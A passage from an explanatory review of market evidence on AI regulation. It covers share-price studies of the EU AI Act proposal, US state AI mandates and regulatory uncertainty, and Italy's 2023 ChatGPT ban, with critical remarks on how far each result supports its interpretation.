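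The closest market test is *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper that examines share prices around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that had both a larger EU presence and faster hiring for AI did better than others. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulation became more valuable. The result only compares companies with each other, so all of them could have lost value, with the experienced ones losing less. If the explanation also holds for frontier AI laws, those laws would favour developers that already publish safety frameworks, which fits the suspicion that Anthropic has a commercial interest in them.

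American evidence on smaller AI laws is also fairly positive. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois business school, describes research on state and local AI mandates by its faculty members William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan. Shareholders viewed laws against the misuse of AI favourably, and companies took real steps to comply. Those laws mostly concern businesses that use AI, so the finding supports the case for rules on banks and employers more than the case for SB 53.

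Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, argues that doubt about future AI rules makes investors demand higher returns, which makes raising money more expensive for companies. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk. It finds that companies whose shares tend to do well when there is more news about AI information and governance also expand their assets faster. The paper treats such news as a sign of clearer rules, which is a generous interpretation because newspapers also write a lot about regulation when the rules are uncertain.

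Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a country loses a frontier model. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of work by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. That seems far too large an effect for a month without a chatbot that few companies had yet built into their work. Investors may have feared a permanent ban, or something else may have hurt the same companies. Even a much smaller effect would support the British government's worry about losing access to models, though Italy's ban resulted from a data-protection order, not a duty to submit models for testing.
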